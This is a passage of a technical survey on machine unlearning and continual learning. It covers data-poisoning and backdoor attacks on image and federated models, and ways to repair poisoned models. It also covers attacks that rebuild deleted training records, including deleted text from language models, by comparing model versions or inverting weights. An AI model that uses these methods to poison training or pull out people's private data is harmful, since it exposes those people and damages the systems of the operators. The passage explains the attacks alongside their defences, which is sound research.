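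Huang, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning with Minimal Gradient Dependence for High Unlearning Ratios*, try to store less of the history instead. With a strongly convex loss, each step shrinks the differences left by earlier steps, so they keep only the last few steps. In the three-point example, after the third point is removed, each step multiplies an earlier difference by $1 - 0.05 \times 6 = 0.7$, and less than 3% of it remains after ten steps. In a nearly flat direction, the factor might be 0.999, and halving the difference would take about 700 steps. Their algorithm also rebuilds the full Hessian, one parameter at a time, for each step it keeps, which is impractical for all but small models.

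### Recomputing the parameters from the data

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) studies how a finished model depends on choices such as the learning rate or the weight of each training example. It calculates the metagradient, the derivative of some measure of the final model (such as its loss on new images) with respect to those choices.

Metagradients with respect to the weights of training examples are closely related to the correction vectors of Qiao and colleagues. After two steps of the three-point run, the third point's correction is $-0.1275$, and the derivative of $\theta$ with respect to that point's weight is $+0.1275$. The correction vectors store this derivative, up to sign, for every parameter and every example. A metagradient combines these derivatives with one chosen measure, giving one number per example, and the chain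 rule gives all these numbers in one backward pass through the run.

The backward pass needs the model's state at every step, from the last to the first. Saving every state takes too much space for a large model, so Engstrom and colleagues developed REPLAY, an algorithm that saves a few and recomputes the rest. It fixes the order of the data and all other random choices, so training from a saved state always leads to the same later states. REPLAY divides the run into $k$ segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then retrains through the last segment, dividing it in the same way, and continues until it has a short stretch of consecutive states in memory. After working backwards through that stretch, it deletes those states and rebuilds the ones before them.

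This takes space for about $k\log_k T$ states and as many training steps as $1 + \log_k T$ full runs. For a run of 1,000 steps with $k = 10$, that is about 30 states and four runs. With $k = 2$ it is about 20 states and 11 runs.

REPLAY keeps the data and discards the past parameters, while a continual learner discards the data and keeps some past parameters. REPLAY's task is easier because the data, the starting point and the random choices determine every later state exactly for any model, whereas K-priors are exact only for some models.

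Computing metagradients still takes more operations than ordinary training. Each step backwards through a gradient update takes two to three times as many as a normal backward pass. Standard training also often produced infinite or useless metagradients, because tiny changes in the data had erratic effects on the final model. Engstrom and colleagues made training smoother by changing the network, for example by scaling down its last layer. They could then use metagradients to choose training data for a two-billion-parameter language model, which raised its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 41.2% to 42.5%.

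### A stronger poisoning attack

The same derivatives show which changes to the training data would do the most damage. Engstrom and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with an adversary who could alter 1,000 of the 40,000 training images (2.5%). Accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. Under the same restrictions, the best earlier attack lowered it by less than one point. The poisoned images also lowered the accuracy of an ordinary network, without the smoothing changes, from 92.8% to 82.6%.

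The new result suggests that deep networks seemed robust to a small share of bad data only because earlier attacks of this kind were weak. Defenders can't assume that accuracy will fall by at most 2.5 points if 2.5% of their training data is untrusted. Engstrom and colleagues shuffled the data and started from random parameters each time they trained the model, but this didn't protect it.

Unlike most outsiders, the adversary had the full training set and knew the training method. The attack is also easy to notice, because a fall of ten points would show up on any clean test set. But defenders can't use a test set to identify which examples caused the fall, and once they find those examples, they still have to repair the damaged model.

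### Repairing a poisoned federated model

Most research on repairing models from stored histories concerns federated learning, in which a server trains one model on data that stay with many clients, such as phones. In each round, the server sends out the current parameters, each client returns a gradient computed from its own data, called an update, and the server combines the updates. Malicious clients can poison the model by sending false updates. The server usually needs many rounds to identify these clients, and by then they have already damaged the model. Retraining without them would make every honest client repeat the whole run.

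In federated learning, the server has never held the data, so it is in much the same position as a continual learner. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) has the server store the parameters of every round and every client's updates. Once the server has identified the malicious clients, it restarts training without them from the initial parameters. It estimates each honest client's update as DeltaGrad does, from the old update and an approximate curvature. To stop errors from building up, it requests exact updates from the clients in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last five. It also requests an exact update whenever an estimate is abnormally large.

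In one test on handwritten digits, 40 of 100 clients were malicious and had planted a backdoor that made the model give their chosen answer for any image with a certain pattern of white pixels. Before recovery, the backdoor worked every time. After FedRecover, it worked 1% of the time and the model's test error was 7%. Full retraining gave the same results, but FedRecover required 88% less work from the clients.

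Cao and colleagues also replayed the honest clients' old updates without correction, and the resulting models did little better than random guessing. This is strong evidence that saved gradients go out of date even when the server has one for every client in every round. Using one curvature estimate for all clients could fail just as badly. A separate correction for each client, together with regular exact gradients from data that still existed, made the history useful.

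FedRecover needs a list of clients to remove, but the list doesn't have to be perfect. It matched full retraining for most ways of combining updates even when the server missed up to half of the malicious clients. With simple averaging, it fell behind once the server missed 40% or more. The missed clients can also attack the repair. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (2025) describes an attack in which clients subtly alter their updates to disrupt unlearning while avoiding detection, and proposes two methods that are more robust.

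*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen et al., 2024) presents Crab, a method that stores less history. Crab keeps updates from the 60% of rounds in which the model changed most and, within those rounds, from the 70% of clients whose updates best matched the overall direction, which comes to 42% of the full history. It also restarts from the latest snapshot that the malicious clients had not affected much. In a run of 40 rounds, this snapshot came from between the fifth and seventh round when 10% of clients were malicious, and from the second or third when half were, so in the worst case most of the run still had to be recomputed.

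During the repair, Crab collects fresh updates from honest clients in every round. It keeps each new update's direction but scales it to the length of the old one. Jiang and colleagues found that Crab was more stable than FedRecover, whose loss often jumped to extreme values. Their test may have been unfair to FedRecover, because its runs were much shorter than the 1,000 to 2,000 rounds Cao and colleagues had used. The more recent *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) uses adversarial updates to undo the poisoning.

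### Storage, and the risk of keeping a history

The table compares the storage needed for 1,000 training steps of the ResNet32 from the first section, with 50,000 training images and 1.85 MB for each snapshot, gradient or correction vector. The federated rows assume 100 clients. The figures assume plain gradient descent, whose state is only the parameters. Adam stores two more numbers per parameter, which triples the size of each state.

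| Method | What it keeps | Size | Data it needs later |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLAY, $k = 10$ | about 30 states | 56 MB | all, in the original order |
| Saving every state | 1,000 snapshots | 1.85 GB | all |
| DeltaGrad | 1,000 snapshots and 1,000 gradients | 3.7 GB | all, including the deleted examples |
| Crab | 600 snapshots and 42,000 updates | 79 GB | honest clients' data, in every repair round |
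| Correction vectors | 50,000 vectors | 93 GB | none |
| FedRecover | 1,000 snapshots and 100,000 updates | 187 GB | honest clients' data, in some rounds |

The correction vectors take up the same space however long the run is, while DeltaGrad's history grows with every step and is larger than the vectors after 25,000 steps. Cao and colleagues estimate that FedRecover would need about 100 TB of storage for a small image network in a larger federated system, with a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds. They consider this acceptable for a modern data centre.

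Histories on this scale are also worth stealing. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who breaks into the server after training could read updates that the server would otherwise have discarded. Huang and colleagues likewise warn that old gradients retain sensitive information about deleted data. The correction vectors are especially revealing, because each one describes the effect of a single record. Qiao and colleagues suggest that users keep their own vectors and submit them when requesting deletion. This would also solve the storage problem, but the operator would then be adding user-supplied numbers directly to the model. A malicious user could send back a different vector, so the operator would need a way to check it, such as a cryptographic fingerprint.

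Deleting a record should also mean deleting the training history it influenced, including old snapshots that an attacker could compare with the new model.

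## Recovering a deleted record from two versions of a model

When a developer deletes one record and retrains, the new parameters differ from the old ones because of that record. Anyone who has both versions can work backwards from the difference. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference to reconstruct deleted records almost perfectly from linear regression models. The observer in the paper has the parameters from before and after the deletion and some public points from the same distribution as the training data, but none of the training data. This observer could be a company that hosts the model for its developer, or anyone who downloads each release.

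### Working backwards in linear regression

Let $\phi_i$ be the features of example $i$, with a 1 at the end for the intercept, so that the model predicts $\phi_i^\top\theta$. Let $C = \sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^\top + \lambda I$, where the sum covers all the training examples and $\lambda$ is the ridge weight. The gradient is zero at the original optimum $\theta_1$, which means that

$$C\theta_1 = \sum_i y_i\phi_i.$$

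Deleting example $k$ removes its term from both sides, so the retrained parameters $\theta_2$ satisfy

$$(C - \phi_k\phi_k^\top)\,\theta_2 = \sum_i y_i\phi_i - y_k\phi_k.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$C(\theta_1 - \theta_2) = (y_k - \phi_k^\top\theta_2)\,\phi_k.$$

The right-hand side is the deleted record's features multiplied by a single number, the later model's error on that record. This vector is also the record's gradient at $\theta_2$ with the sign reversed. Since the last feature is 1, the vector's last entry is the error, and dividing the vector by that entry gives the features.

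Suppose a developer fits a line to the points $(1, 1)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(3, 2)$ without a ridge penalty. The slope is 0.5 and the intercept 0.667. After the developer deletes the third point, the line passes exactly through the other two, with slope 1 and intercept 0. The earlier parameters minus the later ones are $(-0.5, 0.667)$, and

$$\begin{pmatrix}14 & 6\\ 6 & 3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\ 0.667\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-3\\ -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

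The ratio of the two entries is 3, which is the deleted input. The later model predicts 3 for that input with an error of $-1$, so the target was 2.

### Public points as the observer's memory

The observer can't compute $C$ exactly because it depends on the private inputs. Bertran and colleagues estimate it by summing $\phi_j\phi_j^\top$ over the public points, ignoring the ridge weight. The sum grows with the number of public points, but this scale factor cancels in the division. To recover the target as well, the observer would have to know how many examples the developer used.

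Multiplying this estimate by the parameter difference is the same as computing

$$\sum_{j \in \text{public}} \phi_j\,\big(\phi_j^\top\theta_1 - \phi_j^\top\theta_2\big),$$

which adds up the public inputs, each weighted by how much the two models disagree about it. Apart from the sign and the ridge term, this is the gradient of a K-prior with the public points in its memory. The public points therefore do the same job for the observer as a rehearsal memory does for a learner: they show how the loss on the missing data changes as the parameters move. They need no labels, and they don't have to come from the training set. Bertran and colleagues derived their method from regression formulas, however, and none of the attacks in this section uses a K-prior.

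Errors in the public sample carry over to the reconstruction. If the estimate of $C$ is off by a matrix $E$, the result is off by $E(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$ before the division, and dividing by a small number can make this error much larger. In the example, public inputs of 2, 2 and 3 give a reconstruction of 2.56 instead of 3. Inputs of 0, 2 and 4, which have the same average as the training inputs but are more spread out, give 6. With inputs of 1, 1 and 2, the differences between the two models' predictions cancel, and the observer has to divide by zero. Larger samples make these problems less likely.

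The reconstruction is a weighted sum of public inputs, so it always gives zero for a feature that no public point has, however large the sample. This gives people with rare features only limited protection. If the deleted person was the only one with the feature, a ridge model's weight for it drops to exactly zero after the deletion, and the observer can read that change directly from the parameters.

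### Logistic regression and fixed embeddings

For other losses, the retrained parameters have no simple formula, but a single step of Newton's method approximates them. This is the influence-function step from the section on K-priors, $\theta_2 \approx \theta_1 + H^{-1}\nabla\ell_k(\theta_1)$, where $H$ is the Hessian over the remaining examples. The observer knows both sets of parameters and solves for the gradient instead:

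$$\nabla\ell_k(\theta_1) \approx H(\theta_2 - \theta_1).$$

The public points again provide the estimate of $H$. In logistic regression, each point contributes $p(1-p)\,\phi_j\phi_j^\top$, where $p$ is the earlier model's prediction for that point. The approximation is good when deleting one record among many barely changes the parameters.

The observer then has to recover the record from the gradient. With logistic regression, the observer can again divide by the intercept's entry. A classifier with several classes has one intercept per class, and the gradient for each is the predicted probability, with 1 subtracted for the correct class. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and the first is correct, the gradients are $-0.8$, 0.7 and 0.1. The observer can identify the label because only the correct class has a negative gradient.

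If the developer trains only a last layer on top of a fixed network, the attack recovers the record's embedding, which is the list of features that the fixed network computes from the record. The observer then searches for an input that produces this embedding.

### Tests on income records and images

Bertran and colleagues split each data set into a private part and a public part. They deleted private records one at a time, retrained the model from scratch after each deletion, and measured the cosine similarity between the deleted record and its reconstruction. A value of 1 means the two point in exactly the same direction. One baseline used the average public point as its reconstruction, and another, MaxDiff, used the public point on which the two models' outputs differed most.

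The first tests used 2018 census survey records from New York, California and Texas. The attack reconstructed records almost perfectly from ridge regression models predicting income, both with the original features and with random features computed from them. It was less exact for logistic regression and support vector machines, but still recovered many records with high similarity. It did worst on support vector machines with random features, where it did about as well as MaxDiff.

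The image tests used MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with three kinds of simple model. The attack beat both baselines in every combination, most clearly on CIFAR-10. MNIST's digits are probably a less demanding test, because most of their pixels are the same black background, so even an average image is fairly similar to all of them.

Some of these models had learned little. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were 40% to 50% accurate, and the income regressions explained between 28% and 35% of the variation. When Bertran and colleagues used a strong existing attack to guess whether people were in the training data of one of these income models, it did little better than chance. An attacker can therefore learn almost nothing from a model by itself and still recover a whole record by comparing it with the next version.

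Full retraining doesn't prevent the reconstruction. The derivation assumes that $\theta_2$ is exactly what the developer would have obtained by training without the record, so perfect unlearning makes the reconstruction more accurate.

### Observers who can only send queries

Earlier attacks needed only the models' outputs. *Updates-Leak* (Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) studied models that had just been updated with new data. The attacker sends the same 100 inputs to the model before and after the update and records how the predicted probabilities changed. With ten classes, this gives 1,000 numbers. To learn how to interpret them, the attacker trains an imitation of the model, called a shadow model, on similar data. The attacker then updates the shadow model with 10,000 known examples, one at a time from the same starting point, and trains another network to infer each added example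 from the changes in the shadow model's outputs.

When the update contained a single example, this attack identified its class 96% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 68% on MNIST, where guessing would give 10%. With 100 new CIFAR-10 images, it identified the most common class among them 29% of the time. Its reconstructions were closer to the true example than a random example of the same class would be, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues point out in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) that the reconstructions did not look much like the originals.

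Chen and colleagues studied an easier attack, in which the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the developer deleted it. This could reveal, for example, that a patient was in a hospital's data. They report the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a deleted record above one that was never in the data. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For a decision tree trained on the Adult income data, an attack that used only the original model had an AUC of 0.497, and comparing the two versions raised it to 0.882. For logistic regression on Instagram check-ins in New York, the AUC rose from 0.490 to 0.983. As in the work of Bertran and colleagues, the developer deleted the record by retraining from scratch.

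### Deep networks

The method of Bertran and colleagues assumes that each version's parameters are optimal for its training data. Training a deep network can end at many different parameter settings, and retraining it with the examples in a different random order changes the parameters even if the data stay the same. This makes exact retraining safer for deep networks than for linear models, although approximate unlearning often removes this protection.

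In *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat the difference between the two sets of parameters as the deleted record's gradient, without correcting for curvature. This works well when the developer unlearns by taking one step that increases the loss on the record, since the difference is then the gradient times the step size. The attacker starts with a random image and adjusts it until its gradient points in the same direction as the parameter difference. A penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels keeps the result looking like a photograph. This technique, gradient inversion, comes from attacks on federated learning. *DRAGD* (2025) uses it against federated unlearning, and one version starts from public data the attacker holds instead of random noise.

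Hu and colleagues recovered recognisable objects after approximate unlearning on three image data sets. After exact retraining, they could not recover clear images unless the training set was tiny. When it held only eight images, some reconstructions were recognisable.

The class of the deleted data was easier to infer, even for users who could only send queries. For each class, the attacker constructs ten artificial inputs that the original model classifies with almost complete confidence. After the deletion, the class whose inputs lose the most confidence is probably the one that lost data. Hu and colleagues tested this on a model fine-tuned with about 50 images per class. When the developer deleted half of a class, the attack identified the right class in all ten cases after approximate unlearning and in seven of ten after retraining. When the developer deleted only five images, it identified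 the right class in nine cases after approximate unlearning and three after retraining. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) instead trains a classifier to infer the forgotten class from the differences between models' parameters.

Approximate unlearning usually mixes two gradients. The developer increases the loss on the deleted record and, to preserve accuracy, reduces the loss on some retained examples. If $g_f$ is the forgotten gradient and $g_r$ the retained one, the parameters change by about

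$$\Delta\theta \approx \eta(\alpha g_f - g_r),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\alpha$ the weight on forgetting. Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025), in *WARP*, separate the two with a probe set of 100 training examples. They compute each example's gradient in both versions of the model and find the main directions that these gradients span. They then remove from $\Delta\theta$ everything along the directions that remain active after unlearning and keep only what lies along directions that were active before it.

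For example, let $g_f = (1, 1)$, $g_r = (3, 0)$ and $\eta = \alpha = 1$, so that $\Delta\theta = (-2, 1)$. If the probe gradients show that retained examples only affect the first parameter, removing that component from $\Delta\theta$ leaves $(0, 1)$. This is much closer in direction to $g_f$ than $\Delta\theta$ is, but it lacks the component that the deleted record shared with the retained ones. A-GEM uses a similar projection for the opposite purpose, to keep new updates from interfering with old data. The probe set gives the attacker the same kind of information that the buffer gives A-GEM.

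Maheri and colleagues tested the attack on an ImageNet classifier, deleting one image at a time and giving the attacker its label. The reconstructions had an average signal-to-noise ratio of 10.74 decibels, so a typical pixel was off by about 29% of the full brightness range. The attack recovered visible features of the deleted images, but the reconstructions were much less accurate than the near-perfect copies from linear regression.

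### Deleted text

Language models leak deleted text even after exact retraining. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, gave their attacker the first half of each deleted passage and access to both models' predictions for the next token. The attack exaggerates the difference between the two models:

$$\log q = \log p_2 + w\,(\log p_1 - \log p_2),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the earlier and later models give a token, and $w$ is greater than 1. If the earlier model gives a surname a probability of 0.2 and the later one 0.02, then $w = 2$ gives it a score of 2, ahead of a common word to which both models give 0.5. The attack considers only tokens that the earlier model finds reasonably likely.

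On a set of news articles, the attack completed 22% of the deleted passages exactly with the small model Phi-1.5, compared with 10% using the earlier version alone. With Llama2-7b, the figures were 44% and 38%, so most of the leak from the larger model came from the earlier version itself, and comparing the two versions added relatively little. Using the later version alone completed about 1% or less, which suggests that retraining protects the text from anyone who never had access to the earlier version.

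*TRACE* (2026) removes the need for a known beginning. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Approximate unlearning changes the embeddings of the tokens it trains on, so comparing the two versions gives the attacker a short list of candidate words. The attack then assembles them into sentences one token at a time, keeping the candidates with the highest

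$$\frac{P_2 - P_1}{P_1^{A}}.$$

$P_1$ and $P_2$ are the text's perplexities under the earlier and later models. Perplexity is low when a model assigns the text high probability. The exponent $A$ increases with the length of the text. Suppose the perplexity of a real sentence rises from 5 to 50 and that of a nonsense string rises from 5,000 to 9,000. With $A = 2$, the sentence scores 1.8 and the nonsense scores 0.00016, even though the nonsense string's perplexity rose by more points.

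After a developer used gradient ascent to remove eight short question-and-answer texts from Llama2-7b, *TRACE* reconstructed 95% of them word for word. It still recovered 71% when the developer removed 128 at once. Ranking candidates by the earlier model's perplexity alone recovered 29% when eight texts were removed, so most of the recovery in that case came from comparing the two versions. The attack was much less effective after exact retraining, but it still recovered a small fraction of the texts word for word.

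In both sets of experiments, the models were fine-tuned on the texts that were later deleted, and *TRACE* recovered more when the fine-tuning lasted longer. A sentence that appeared once in a large pretraining collection would probably be harder to recover.

### Records that nobody asked to delete

A deletion can also expose somebody else's data. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a median. Suppose five people have incomes of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand, and a service publishes the median, 40. The person with 60 then asks for deletion. If the service uses the lower of the two middle values when the number of people is even, it now publishes 30, which is the exact income of someone who didn't ask for deletion.

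This leak may be due to the median itself, which reveals one person's income even before any deletion. Cohen and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result. They construct a task that an algorithm can solve once with differential privacy, but where retraining after each deletion lets an attacker reconstruct almost the whole data set. The attacker needs to control only a few records, and that number can grow arbitrarily slowly with the size of the data set.

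In this task, the number of marked records determines which questions about the other records the algorithm must answer. The attacker owns all the marked records and deletes them one by one. Each deletion can require the algorithm to answer a new group of questions, and approximate answers to enough of them determine the data.

The proof uses an artificial task and doesn't show that ordinary classifiers leak this much. When Chen and colleagues tested whether deleting one record exposed the membership of the others, the AUC stayed below 0.6. But the proof does show that deletion isn't always safe for everyone else, even when the developer retrains perfectly.

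Cohen and colleagues propose a different requirement, which they call undeleted-safe. Someone who knows only the first output and the deleted values should be able to simulate all the later outputs. A published sum meets this requirement because that person can subtract the deleted values from the old total. The exact median does not, because the median after a deletion comes from a record that the person has not seen. The definition deliberately does not protect the person whose record is deleted.

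### Withholding parameters

An operator can withhold the parameters and only answer queries, but for simple models this may give no protection. An attacker can work out the intercept and slope of the fitted line from its predictions at 0 and 1. For a linear model with more features, the attacker needs only one query per parameter if the answers are exact.

Deleted records are better protected when a model gives less detailed answers. Chen and colleagues compared several options for a logistic regression model trained on check-ins. The table shows how well an attack that also used logistic regression identified deleted records.

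| What the operator releases | AUC |
|---|---|
| All class probabilities | 0.969 |
| Only the highest probability | 0.948 |
| Probabilities softened with a temperature | 0.610 |
| Only the predicted class | 0.546 |
| Probabilities from a differentially private model, $\epsilon = 4.64$ | 0.519 |
| Probabilities from a differentially private model, $\epsilon = 0.7$ | 0.500 |

Releasing only the predicted class works because one deletion rarely changes it. Chen and colleagues warn that attackers can partly reconstruct the hidden probabilities by sending many slightly different queries. For language models, withholding the parameters helps less. In one comparison, *TRACE* recovered 76% of the deleted texts with the parameters and 55% with only the token probabilities. A developer also can't withhold parameters that people have already downloaded.

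### Deleting in batches

If the developer deletes several records at once, the observer of a linear model recovers only the sum of their contributions. Suppose the line's training data had also included $(4, 2)$, and the developer deleted it together with $(3, 2)$. The later model is off by $-1$ and $-2$ on these points, so the observer obtains $-1 \times (3, 1) - 2 \times (4, 1) = (-11, -3)$. The ratio of these two numbers is about 3.67, which does not match the input of any record.

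Deleting records in batches is a useful extra precaution, but it makes people wait for their deletion and gives them no guarantee. An attacker who contributed $(4, 2)$ and asked for its deletion can subtract its share and recover the other point. Large models also have enough parameters to keep many records apart, as the recovery of 71% of 128 deleted texts shows. Hu and colleagues found a few recognisable images after a batch of 128, though most were unreadable. In tests by Chen and colleagues, deleting 0.2% of the records together lowered the AUC from 0.972 to 0.842.

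### Disguising the parameter difference

Maheri and colleagues propose a defence called WARP, which uses the fact that different parameters can produce the same predictions. For example, a model that predicts $abx$ makes the same predictions with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$ as with $a = 6$ and $b = 1$. Deep networks have many such symmetries. WARP moves the parameters along them, or in directions that barely change predictions on the retained data, while reducing the deleted records' gradients. The difference between the two versions then includes a large change unrelated to the deletion.

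In the ImageNet test, this increased the typical pixel error from about 29% to 43% of the brightness range. Its effect on membership attacks with full access to both models varied between unlearning methods. The AUC fell from 0.659 to 0.533 for one but only from 0.938 to 0.907 for another. Test accuracy never fell by more than about one percentage point.

A symmetry can hide information only until an attacker works out how to reverse it. In the two-parameter example, multiplying $a$ by $b$ is enough. Real networks are harder to align, but WARP offers no guarantee like differential privacy's. WARP also can't protect linear regression, where different parameters normally give different predictions, so Bertran and colleagues' attack would still work.

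Developers can also add noise to the unlearning step, remove small parameters, or train a little more after the deletion. Hu and colleagues conclude that all three sacrifice too much accuracy, but by their own figures, training on 100 additional images at a moderate learning rate blurred the reconstructions and raised accuracy by 17% relative to the undefended model. Further training worked less well against *TRACE*, because it enlarged the list of candidate words without removing the difference in perplexity.

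### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these defences that limits what any observer can learn about a record, including an observer with better methods than those published so far. It has to cover everything the developer releases. If the developer trains the first model with differential privacy and then retrains from scratch without the deleted record, the second model doesn't depend on that record, so the two models together reveal no more about it than $\epsilon$ for the first model allows. But if the developer uses an unlearning step computed from the deleted record, without enough noise, that step can expose the record.

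Every new model uses the data of the people who stay. After ten separate deletions, the developer has released eleven models. If each has $\epsilon = 0.1$, the simplest bound allows one person's record to raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of about 3, compared with 1.1 for a single model. Keeping the total $\epsilon$ fixed requires adding more noise to each model, which lowers accuracy.

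Cohen and colleagues avoid this drawback for sums. Their algorithm adds noise once, to the first total, and then subtracts each deleted value exactly. The later totals reveal nothing more about the people who remain, however many others leave. But anyone who compares two consecutive totals learns the exact value that was deleted between them.

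## Rebuilding past data from the weights: ReCL and BrainWash

Comparing two versions of a model can expose a deleted record, but even a single version holds traces of its training data. A learner that kept no old examples can use these traces to build a substitute for a buffer. An attacker who has the weights can do the same, then choose new training data that will make the learner forget.

### Trained weights as a sum of training examples

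A classifier that already gets every training example right can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. Its weights keep growing, but their direction settles down. For some networks, this direction satisfies the conditions for the largest possible margin, which is how clearly the network gets its least certain training examples right, relative to the size of its weights. Suppose there are two classes with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and the sign of the network's score $\Phi$ is its answer. After rescaling, the weights satisfy

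$$\theta = \sum_i \mu_i\, y_i \nabla\Phi(\theta; x_i), \qquad \mu_i \ge 0,$$

where $\mu_i$ is above zero only for examples on the margin. The zero-gradient condition behind K-priors similarly makes a ridge model's parameters a weighted sum of its examples' features.

*Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel, 2024) turns this condition into a replay method called ReCL. Before each new task, ReCL starts with random images and adjusts them, together with the coefficients $\mu_i$, until the sum is as close as possible to the actual weights. It also penalises pixel values outside the allowed range. The learner then trains on the new data and the rebuilt images together. ReCL has to store the number of past training examples, but it needs no buffer or separate generator. Haim and colleagues developed the underlying technique in 2022 as a privacy attack.

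The theory covers networks in which multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $c$. A model that predicts $abx$ qualifies, since doubling $a$ and $b$ makes the output four times as large. Adding a bias at the end breaks the condition, because doubling all the parameters turns $abx + d$ into $4abx + 2d$, which is not a fixed multiple of the original output. A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, causes the same problem, because $x + abx$ becomes $x + 4abx$. Simple fully connected and convolutional networks can meet the condition, but ResNets and vision transformers don't. The theory also assumes that the network trains until it fits all its data.

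### Many data sets fit the same weights

Suppose a linear classifier has the training examples $(1, 3)$ with label 1, $(-1, 1)$ with label $-1$, and $(4, 2)$ with label 1. The weights with the largest margin are $(1, 0)$, which give the scores 1, $-1$ and 4. The condition holds with coefficients of $\frac{1}{4}$ and $\frac{3}{4}$ for the first two examples:

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(1, 3) - \tfrac{3}{4}(-1, 1) = (1, 0).$$

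The third example is not on the margin, so it does not contribute to the weights. A single example $(1, 0)$ would also satisfy the condition, as would the pair $(1, 100)$ and $(1, -100)$ with coefficients of $\frac{1}{2}$ each. We therefore cannot tell from the weights which of these data sets was used.

*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky et al., 2025) proves that this problem extends to two-layer networks. Two examples can be merged into one, or one split into two, without violating the condition, as long as the new points have the same label and activate the same neurons. If the training data leave some direction of the input space unused, as images of digits do when their corner pixels are always black, the false data sets can be arbitrarily far from the real one. In one experiment, reconstructions from different starting points satisfied the condition almost equally well, but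 some came much closer to the real data than others.

Outside knowledge, such as the range of pixel values, rules out many false answers. A learner knows this range because it prepared the data. An attacker can often guess it, so Refael and colleagues suggest shifting all the training data by a secret amount. They don't prove that this is secure, since the attacker might be able to infer the shift from the model. According to *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (2026), the choice of training algorithm also affects how much such attacks recover, but choosing a different algorithm doesn't give a guarantee like that of differential privacy.

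The amount of data matters too. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) explains that the condition gives one equation per weight, while the unknowns are all the values in all the training examples. In its main experiment, ReCL had to rebuild at most 800 images of 784 pixels, or about 630,000 values, from a handwritten-digit network with about 1.8 million weights. With the full MNIST training set, the first four tasks would contain about 38 million values, too many to recover exactly. *ImpMIA* (2025) notes that reconstructions of this kind have worked only for simple models and up to a few thousand examples.

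Replay may not need exact recovery. In the compact memory of Jung and colleagues, one synthetic input could stand in for several real ones. A blend of several old images is useless for identifying a person but may still help a learner. Janetzky and colleagues found some support for this when they tuned ReCL. Settings chosen to make the rebuilt images look more like stored real ones gave worse results than settings chosen to best satisfy ReCL's own objective.

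### How much ReCL reduces forgetting

The main test split handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each, with 100 training images per digit. The network had to choose among all ten digits without being told which task an image came from. The replay buffer held 10% of the old images.

| Learner | Final accuracy | With ReCL | Backward transfer | With ReCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 50.3% | 73.2% | $-39.3$ | $-14.5$ |
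| Elastic Weight Consolidation | 40.7% | 68.1% | $-28.2$ | $-15.5$ |
| A-GEM | 37.0% | 63.3% | $-35.9$ | $-12.4$ |
| Experience replay | 68.6% | 71.9% | $-35.5$ | $-27.9$ |

ReCL on its own did better than experience replay with real images, even though it stores none. Elastic Weight Consolidation and A-GEM improved greatly when combined with ReCL, but partly because they had done worse without it than a learner with no protection against forgetting.

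On CIFAR-10, ReCL raised the unprotected network's accuracy from 15.9% to 20.2%, about what a network would score if it knew only the last task. When the tasks shared the same labels, which makes forgetting less severe, ReCL halved the forgetting on digits but raised accuracy by only 1.6 points. Adding ReCL to other methods slightly lowered accuracy in a few cases. ReCL also raised the accuracy of two networks that the theory doesn't cover, AlexNet by 4.8% and a ResNet by about 3%, although the ResNet forgot slightly more.

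ReCL failed when the learner saw each example only once. It began to help after two passes over the data and generally helped more with further passes. Like K-priors, ReCL depends on training that is nearly complete.

### BrainWash and its two-level objective

Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2023), in *BrainWash*, study an attacker who has the learner's current parameters and the data for its next task. The attacker can add a limited amount of noise to the new data but has no data from earlier tasks, and doesn't know how the learner protects itself against forgetting. The aim is to find noise $\delta$ that does the most damage to old tasks once the learner has trained on the altered data:

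$$\max_{\delta} \sum_{\text{old}} \ell\big(\tilde\theta(\delta); \hat{x}, \hat{y}\big), \qquad \tilde\theta(\delta) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{\text{new}} \ell(\theta; x + \delta_x, y).$$

The second formula predicts which parameters the learner will reach, and the first finds the noise that makes those parameters perform worst on the old tasks, with no pixel changing by more than a limit $\epsilon$.

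The inputs $\hat{x}$ with labels $\hat{y}$ stand in for the missing data. Abbasi and colleagues create them by model inversion, which adjusts artificial images until the model assigns them to a chosen old class. The method favours images that are smooth and produce typical activity inside the network. Many networks store the average and spread of this activity in their normalisation layers, which gives the attacker a rough description of the old data.

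Suppose the one-parameter model has learned the example $(2, 6)$, so $\theta = 3$. The next example is $(1, 3)$, which the model already fits, and the attacker can change its input by up to 0.3. Raising the input to 1.3 moves the parameter to $3/1.3 = 2.31$ and increases the old example's loss from 0 to 0.96. Lowering the input to 0.7 moves the parameter to 4.29 and increases the loss to 3.31, so the attacker chooses 0.7.

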